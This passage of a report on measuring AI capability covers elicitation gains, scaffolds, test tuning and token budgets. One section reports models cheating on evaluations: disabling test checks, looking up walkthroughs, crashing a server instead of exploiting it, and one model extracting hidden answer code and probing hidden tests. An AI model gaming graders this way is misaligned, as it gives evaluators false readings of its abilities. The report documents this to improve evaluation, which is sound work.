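If a model scores 40 per cent alone and 50 per cent with a new tool, and a model without the tool needs five times the training compute to reach 50 per cent, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

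Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, though many of these estimates are lower bounds. UK AISI's remark that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times the training compute uses the same two numbers as the ends of a range, which they are not in the paper.

The estimate for Toolformer shows why. Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times, but the data didn't show how much more.

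| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of original compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
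| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning costs very little, so outsiders could plausibly compete. But its gains are often confined to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. A gain of 3,900 for InstructGPT does not mean that fine-tuning made the model 3,900 times better overall.

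These figures also date from 2023, and several of the techniques are now routine. Models that reason at length before answering already do much of what the step-by-step prompt was meant to make them do, so adding the prompt to one of them probably wouldn't improve performance by another factor of 9. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessment, tried to extend the analysis over time but concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed on how well different techniques combine.

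The unit is hard for an outside evaluator to use on a new model. Estimating C′ properly requires a family of models that differ in training compute and little else, and usually only the developer has one. The main calculation also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which Davidson and colleagues report separately. As a result, Team B's larger token budget would count as a gain in training compute even though Team B hadn't invented anything.

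Time horizons, another possible common unit, express ability in hours of human work, but equal multiples don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's measurements using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A scaffold that multiplies a weak model's time horizon by ten may improve ability less than one that triples a strong model's.

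### Weak baselines, tuned tests and lucky runs

The easiest way to produce a large gain is to compare a new method with a poor one. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent with a plain prompt, 38 per cent with a standard scaffold and 40 per cent with a new scaffold. The new scaffold doubles the plain prompt's score but improves on the standard scaffold by only two percentage points. The LATS figure in the table above has this problem because it compares LATS with a basic prompt containing a few solved examples.

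A team can weaken a baseline unintentionally. For example, it may spend six weeks on its own scaffold and an afternoon installing its rival's, then test the rival's with a missing tool or the wrong prompt format. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any substantial discrepancy. Letting the rival run its own set-up on the same hidden tasks would be better still.

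Tuning on the test tasks is harder for a reader to notice. The network calls failing to keep tuning data separate from final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It can happen gradually. For example, someone might see that an agent failed three test tasks because it never looked in the backup folder, and add a line to the prompt telling it to look there. The score rises, but the added line doesn't help on tasks without a backup folder.

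METR treats a development score well above the test score as a warning that the set-up is overfitted to the development tasks. It suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score. This check only works if the test tasks are still unseen, because a team that has tuned on all its tasks will find no difference between its development and test scores.

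Luck matters because agents don't behave the same way every time. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. If a set-up behaved like this on 200 tasks, with an even chance of success on each of the mixed ones, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of ten runs would on average be about 3 points above the true figure, which is most of the gap between Teams A and B at equal budgets.

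Making many attempts is legitimate when the set-up can be used to identify a correct answer without outside help. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent. A hacker who needs only one working attack can see which attempt worked, so 89 per cent may be the right figure for that threat. Someone who wants a diagnosis can't tell which of ten answers is correct. The two teams have to report the same measure, or one team's method will appear more than four times as good as the other's.

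### When the model cheats

A model can also get a high score without solving the tasks. CAISI staff searched the centre's old test transcripts for such cases, and *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) distinguishes two types. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere, for example by searching the internet for a walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. On one coding benchmark, models passed tests by disabling the checks inside them.

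CAISI found that models succeeded by cheating in only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of transcripts on two public benchmarks, but in at least 4.8 per cent on an internal test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities. In that test, they crashed the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the vulnerability. Over 200 runs, a 4.8 per cent rate would produce nearly ten false successes, more than the eight-task gap between Teams A and B at equal budgets.

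When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results under two other scoring rules.

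| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, the scaffold and the runs are the same. Discarding the cheating runs is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. If METR had accepted the cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of both.

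METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A team claiming that a new scaffold had doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have found it very hard to prove with this suite.

Cheating by models can also distort a comparison, even when both teams use the same scoring rule. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A team might add a line urging the model to get the highest possible score, see the pass rate go up, and conclude that it had found a better prompt. The increase may come entirely from more cheating, and the team could miss this unless somebody reads the successful runs as carefully as the failed ones. At METR, software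 and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

Longer and less clear-cut tasks create other difficulties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If two teams compare their scaffolds on a task like that, the judges should not know whose work they are reading, and there should be enough judges to show how much they disagree.

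## Developers' training and agent products compared with evaluators' scaffolds

Very few published tests compare a developer's elicitation with an evaluator's on the same tasks. METR has made two. In March 2024 it measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 and how much METR's own scaffolds could improve it further. In February 2026 it compared two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the scaffolds it normally uses. The other comparison comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's new flagship model with ARC Prize's own minimal software and with OpenAI's method for managing long conversations.

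### What OpenAI and METR each added to GPT-4

METR's study of GPT-4, a model now long obsolete, is still unusual because METR could use the base model, the version from before any post-training. A base model continues the text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or use tools. METR showed what OpenAI's post-training had contributed by running the base model and two later releases with the same simple scaffold. It then kept the June 2023 release fixed and improved the scaffold.

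METR built four scaffolds, which roughly follow its own progress over the previous year:

- "Basic" gives the model a short prompt and lets it run Python code and Bash commands (typed instructions to the computer). The software picks the actions out of the model's plain text.
- "Chat" uses OpenAI's own message format and its syntax for calling tools.
- "All tools" adds tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, along with better prompts and fewer ways for the agent to break.
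- "All tools + RM" adds a reward model, a second model that rates proposed actions. At every step GPT-4 proposes eight actions and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest rating. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, and METR had used none of them to develop its agents. Some tasks were typical agent work, such as repairing a broken server or building a small web service. But 151 tested question answering and reasoning, and these carried about 61 per cent of the weight. There were only two cybersecurity tasks and one machine-learning experiment. METR ran each task from the small families three times, which tripled its weight.

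Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed much. The reward model roughly doubled the tokens used per step because it had to read everything the agent read, but the budget was large enough to cover this.

| Model and scaffold | Success rate | Source of the improvement |
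|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, "basic" | 5% ± 2 | Starting point |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, "basic" | 30% ± 6 | OpenAI's post-training |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, "all tools + RM" | 38% ± 6 | METR's scaffold and reward model |

METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points, though the figures in the table give 25, presumably because of rounding. METR gained about as much by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points.

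The error bars come from bootstrapping. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, so that some can appear several times and others not at all, and calculates the success rate on the tasks drawn. It repeats this many times. The error bar covers the middle 95 per cent of these success rates and shows how much the score might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

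OpenAI's gain is much too large for the choice of tasks to explain, but METR's could be due to chance. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for METR's improvement would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so METR's year of scaffold work might have added nothing or twice what the test showed. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might have narrowed that range, but METR reports only that the gain was not statistically significant.

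### Why the GPT-4 estimates could be wrong

METR gives several reasons why it may have overestimated or underestimated the gains from elicitation, some of which concern OpenAI's share of the gains and others METR's own.

OpenAI's share of the gain may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Better prompts would have raised the 5 per cent starting point and reduced the gain attributed to post-training. METR also doesn't report running its best scaffold on the base model, so the study can't show how far a good scaffold could have made up for the lack of post-training.

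The choice of tasks may have exaggerated all the differences. METR picked tasks it thought would have an informative level of difficulty for its agents. For some task families, it first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and kept the family only if that agent solved something. A set with more very easy and very hard tasks would probably have shown smaller gaps, since every agent would pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

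METR's own share may be too low, mainly because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That service supported supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and it probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR might have done substantially better with full access to the weights. It also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of good actions. Few of its tasks involved dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less training and left more easy improvements for others to find.

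The comparison also favours OpenAI, which began with a model that failed 95 per cent of the tasks, while METR began after OpenAI had already made the easiest improvements. Gaining 8 points on top of competent post-training may be harder than gaining the first 8 points above a base model.

The study is good evidence that OpenAI's training mattered far more than METR's scaffolds, but weak evidence about which organisation had more skilful staff, because METR could not attempt the kind of training that produced OpenAI's gain. OpenAI also supplied METR with computing credits and technical support, and Anthropic had collaborated on the early fine-tuning experiments, so METR's work was not purely an outsider's.

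Nothing in the study suggests that METR found anything new to OpenAI. Using a trained model to choose among several outputs was already a public technique in 2023, when Davidson and colleagues included a version of it in their review. METR did show how easily a scaffold can lower a model's score. When it ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain software library, with the same GPT-4 model, both did noticeably worse than METR's "basic" scaffold.

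METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agent work, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

In the same month METR published its elicitation guidelines, which included some baseline agents for others to use. It wrote that it expected labs to have "significantly better agents". These would have more advanced browsing tools, make better use of images, spend more computation on choosing each action and manage long contexts better. (A model's context is the text that it can take into account at one time.)

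Two years later, anyone could buy agents from the labs. Some people doubted METR's time horizon estimates because METR used general-purpose scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex. METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had therefore run both products on its tasks.

| Scaffold | Maker | How it works | Tuned for |
|---|---|---|---|
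| ReAct | METR's version of a common design | The agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats | No particular model |
| Triframe | METR | Before each action, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions and several rate them; only the top-rated action goes ahead | Reasoning models in general |
| Codex | OpenAI | A simple loop like ReAct's, with a better file-editing tool and much longer prompts | OpenAI's models |
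| Claude Code | Anthropic | A main loop that can start subagents to search code or plan, also with much longer prompts | Anthropic's models |

Triframe is more elaborate than either product in that it compares several possible actions at every step, as METR's GPT-4 agent did with its reward model. Codex takes one action after another. METR had by then built one of the features it had expected to find at the labs.

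METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and for GPT-5 with Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better with that scaffold than with METR's other one. The researcher ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. Both products needed small changes to work in METR's test system: messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left, and automatic retries when a request timed out.

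The researcher also read the transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse than METR's scaffolds, looking for faults that might have held the products back. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored those runs. A scanner searched all the runs for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the ones it flagged.

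METR again used bootstrapping to compare the results. In each resample, METR could estimate a time horizon for both scaffolds and see which was longer:

- With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is practically a coin toss.
- With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. That favours METR's scaffold, but METR did not consider it statistically significant.

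These percentages show how often one scaffold beat the other, not by how much. METR gives no confidence interval for the difference between the scaffolds, and its estimates for single models are very imprecise. On the same suite, it put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480). The comparison between scaffolds would be somewhat more precise because both were tested on the same tasks. Still, Claude Code could plausibly be 10 or 20 per cent better than ReAct without the test showing it.

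The suite is also weak on long tasks, since only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Features such as to-do lists and subagents should help most on long ones, so the suite may have too few long tasks to show what these features add.

METR has evidence that a change of scaffold can affect its results. When it moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, scored significantly higher under the old system, and METR took this as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under the old system and 6.0 under the new one. On the new tasks the differences for both models were very minor, so scaffold effects of this size may depend on the choice of tasks.

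### Tokens, missing users and rough wrappers

Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than METR's scaffolds. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. To see whether this was enough, the researcher plotted each agent's score against the tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each token count as failures. If an agent submits many of its answers just before the limit, the budget may have been too small.

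The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not levelled off as clearly as the researcher wanted, so METR ran that combination again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why Claude Code did not perform better.

A more serious limit is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the agent's work and correcting it as they go. METR's tasks leave the agent entirely alone. The transcripts contain some mistakes that an attentive user would have caught:

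- GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by addressing a user who didn't exist, for example by offering to save its changes to the project's version history.
- Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.
- In a task that allowed only a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 repeatedly wrote a script that used up most of them and forgot to print the answers.

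The products might therefore be better than METR's scaffolds at the work Anthropic and OpenAI designed them for. METR's adaptations of the products were also still rough. The researcher thought small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could make the products moderately better.

The researcher ran Codex with ordinary GPT-5 to compare it more directly with Triframe. OpenAI also offered GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better suited to Codex. The researcher doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect, since METR estimates that Opus 4.5's time horizon is only one and a half times GPT-5's.

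METR's earlier tests make such a large effect less likely. In November 2025, Codex had already performed worse than METR's own scaffold with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though on slightly different tasks. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement with either. In five tests with different models, METR has not found that developers' products outperform its scaffolds on software tasks that an agent does alone.

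### What a public product leaves out

None of this refutes METR's 2024 expectation, which covered all the agents that labs have, not only the ones they sell. A product has to respond quickly, cost an acceptable amount and work for customers who give vague instructions. An internal research team can ignore these constraints. It might let an agent run for days, use hundreds of copies at once or give it tools that would be unsafe to sell. METR's test doesn't cover these set-ups.

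Even when a developer releases a new method, customers may not get it by default. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new way for Codex to keep information when a long job exceeds the model's context. Codex had previously used compaction, in which the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. Each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. With the new method, Astra keeps notes from one context to the next and can search its earlier messages and tool outputs.

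At launch this was an experimental feature that users had to turn on in a settings file, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. An evaluator who installed Codex on launch day and kept the default settings would have tested an older method than the one OpenAI already had. OpenAI must also have had the new method for some time before the launch to build and test it.

The hidden lead was probably not enormous in late 2025, if OpenAI's unverified assurance to METR about sharing its most powerful techniques was true.

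### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's comparison concerns the management of long contexts, one of the features on METR's 2024 list. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. Each turn, the model receives the state of the game as text and chooses an action, without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game by long trial and error doesn't get full marks.

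Because one game can take hundreds of actions, the score depends heavily on how much the model retains from one action to the next. ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses, its word for scaffolds:

- The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and decides which of them to carry forward.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

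Suppose that on turn 30 the model works out that a yellow switch opens the gate only while the player is carrying a block. With the Standard harness, the model has this rule on turn 31 only if it wrote it down. If it noted only that it pressed the yellow switch, it has to work out the rule again. With the adapter, the reasoning from turn 30 is still available on turn 31, and the summary will probably contain the rule later on.

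OpenAI had demonstrated this effect five weeks before Astra's launch, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees write that they were surprised the model had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, since it could finish the video game Pokémon FireRed. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

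They replaced this with retained reasoning and compaction. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize's harness had therefore removed something the model was trained to use.

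Astra's results on the hidden games show the same pattern. The costs are for complete runs, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,000 | $19,000 |
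| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,000 | $17,000 |

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean very little. The difference between the harnesses means more, because it is at least 35 points at every level of reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

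The adapter achieved this gain without more computation. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times as fast.

Astra partly made up for the Standard harness's limits by taking good notes. It invented a compact notation for each game. One line might record the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser than those of other models. This may help explain why Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, compared with 7.8 per cent for Sol.

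### Which ARC-AGI-3 score counts

OpenAI gave a score of 99.9 per cent in the opening of its launch post and said the benchmark had reached its ceiling. Many reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

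ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it believes a future system with general intelligence should solve the games with this minimal interface. It had good reason to distrust special software when it launched the benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* recounts a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The builders had evidently put their own understanding of the first game into the harness.

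OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers get. Every score, including one from a minimal harness, depends on the software as well as the model. The company says this was not the first time that a generic harness had dropped its models' reasoning and produced a surprisingly low result. It recommends that anyone comparing models use evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction.

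François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had largely accepted this in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but had no objection to general settings that any customer can use. He thought companies using different settings might not be compared on equal terms, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

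Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. TNW is right about OpenAI's customers, because OpenAI publicly explains how to turn the features on. Rivals can't apply OpenAI's software to their own models, but they can build their own versions of retained reasoning and compaction.

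The 62.7 per cent score is better for ranking models under equal conditions, but it underestimates what Astra can do, for which 99.9 per cent is the relevant score. Neither score settles the wider argument about artificial general intelligence, and ARC Prize explicitly declines to claim that Astra has it.

OpenAI clearly had the better scaffold here, but ARC Prize had not been trying to get the highest score. By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, not even the ability to run code. It also knew about compaction, because Chollet mentions long discussions with OpenAI about how to test with it. Even OpenAI, whose method this was, did not know how much the harness was lowering its models' scores until it investigated the low results, partly because of ARC Prize's published analysis of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. If Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is correct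 about an independent builder's result with Claude Opus 5, a near-perfect score doesn't require OpenAI's adapter.

The evaluators' different aims probably explain much of the contrast between these results and METR's. METR's guidelines call for the best available scaffold, including some way to manage long tasks within the context limit, and METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds built to perform well. ARC Prize deliberately left most of that work to the model, and OpenAI's features then improved the results greatly. A developer's lead in scaffolding can disappear quickly once it documents its method. ARC Prize published results with OpenAI's features five weeks after OpenAI's post about them. But METR could not have repeated OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 without the weights, however well OpenAI had described it.

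## What larger token budgets revealed

Raising the token budget is the simplest kind of elicitation, because anyone who can pay for the tokens can do it. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations usually allowed. UK AISI also tried large budgets on software, mathematics and medicine, with mixed results. If developers had been testing their models with the usual smaller budgets, the two evaluators had found performance gains that developers' risk assessments missed.

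### Capability as a curve

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a curve showing a model's score at each token budget describes its capability better than any single score. An evaluator can produce this curve up to 50 million tokens by letting attempts run that long and noting when each one succeeds, whereas stopping every attempt at 2 million tokens gives only one score.

An agent can use a budget of 50 million tokens serially or in parallel. In serial use, all the tokens go into one long attempt, which gives the agent time to test its work, notice mistakes and try another approach. Long attempts of this kind rely on compaction or a similar technique. Parallel use divides the tokens among separate attempts, for example ten of 5 million tokens each, in the hope that one succeeds.

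The best choice can lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares these options using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In theory, keeping the best of several independent attempts raises the rating by the same amount each time the total compute doubles. After their first few compactions, coding agents working serially improved no faster than this. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions scored 264 points more than a single long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

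A fixed token cap affects long tasks most. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, UK AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token use with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person eight hours would therefore need about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task needs a million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million allows it but rules out the eight-hour task, however capable the model is.

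Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and newer models may need fewer tokens. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest cyber tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Each task would take a person at least eight hours.

### The March 2026 cyber study

For UK AISI's March study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both used compaction or something similar.

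All the models benefited from larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports gains up to 100 million tokens in the institute's tests of simulated attacks on whole networks.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rates UK AISI measured, so further gains quickly become expensive. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points from a budget 25 times as large. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

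Still, 50 million tokens cost surprisingly little. UK AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one, though some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each.

To help choose a budget, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

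The two evaluators could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Their samples showed that bigger budgets helped, but were too small to measure success rates precisely. Lyptus Research, another outside group, saw a similar effect. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder.

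### Software, mathematics and medicine

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested whether larger token budgets also help outside cybersecurity. The team, mostly from UK AISI, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using the same simple ReAct scaffold with compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

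The table compares the team's largest budgets with those typical of published tests. Where published budgets vary, the fourth column shows the gain beyond the largest. The last column compares ten smaller attempts with one long attempt at the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain beyond typical budget | Gain from ten attempts instead of one |
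|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

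In its summary, UK AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the tiny gains in the table, because most of the 25 per cent lies within budgets that others use. Some published tests of these benchmarks already allow 7 or 16 million tokens. Gains had levelled off similarly in METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

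The gain in mathematics is larger but less certain, because the team used only twelve FrontierMath problems. Three of the newer models also did worse on these problems with ten attempts than with one long attempt, possibly because splitting the budget left each attempt too short to finish the work.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The benchmark grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors, and the models had no tools for it. UK AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The 28-point gain from ten attempts overstates the benefit to a patient, because a question counts as solved if any one answer is good enough. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in an attempt, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models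 often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Larger budgets don't always help, even in cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate*, models solved more offensive challenges as the spending limit rose, but on a defensive benchmark the strongest models came close to their best score within about 20 tool calls.

UK AISI writes that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues found good evidence of this on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The relationship was weak on the other three benchmarks. Results were also mixed in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

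### From two hours to fourteen

UK AISI also estimated how a larger token budget changes time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. For the most capable models on its cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

A sevenfold rise is about 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, the institute had estimated that the time horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months. An evaluator who kept the smaller budget would have had to wait that long for a new model to match what an existing one could already do with the larger budget.

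The conversion is rough because the doubling time depends on the period and the token budget. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times in days.

| Doubling time | Token budget | Time for 2.8 doublings |
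|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months, the estimate from February 2026 | 2.5 million | About 13 months |
| 67 to 91 days, for the past year's models | 2.5 million | About 6 to 8 months |
| 40 to 50 days, for the past year's models | 50 million | About 4 to 5 months |

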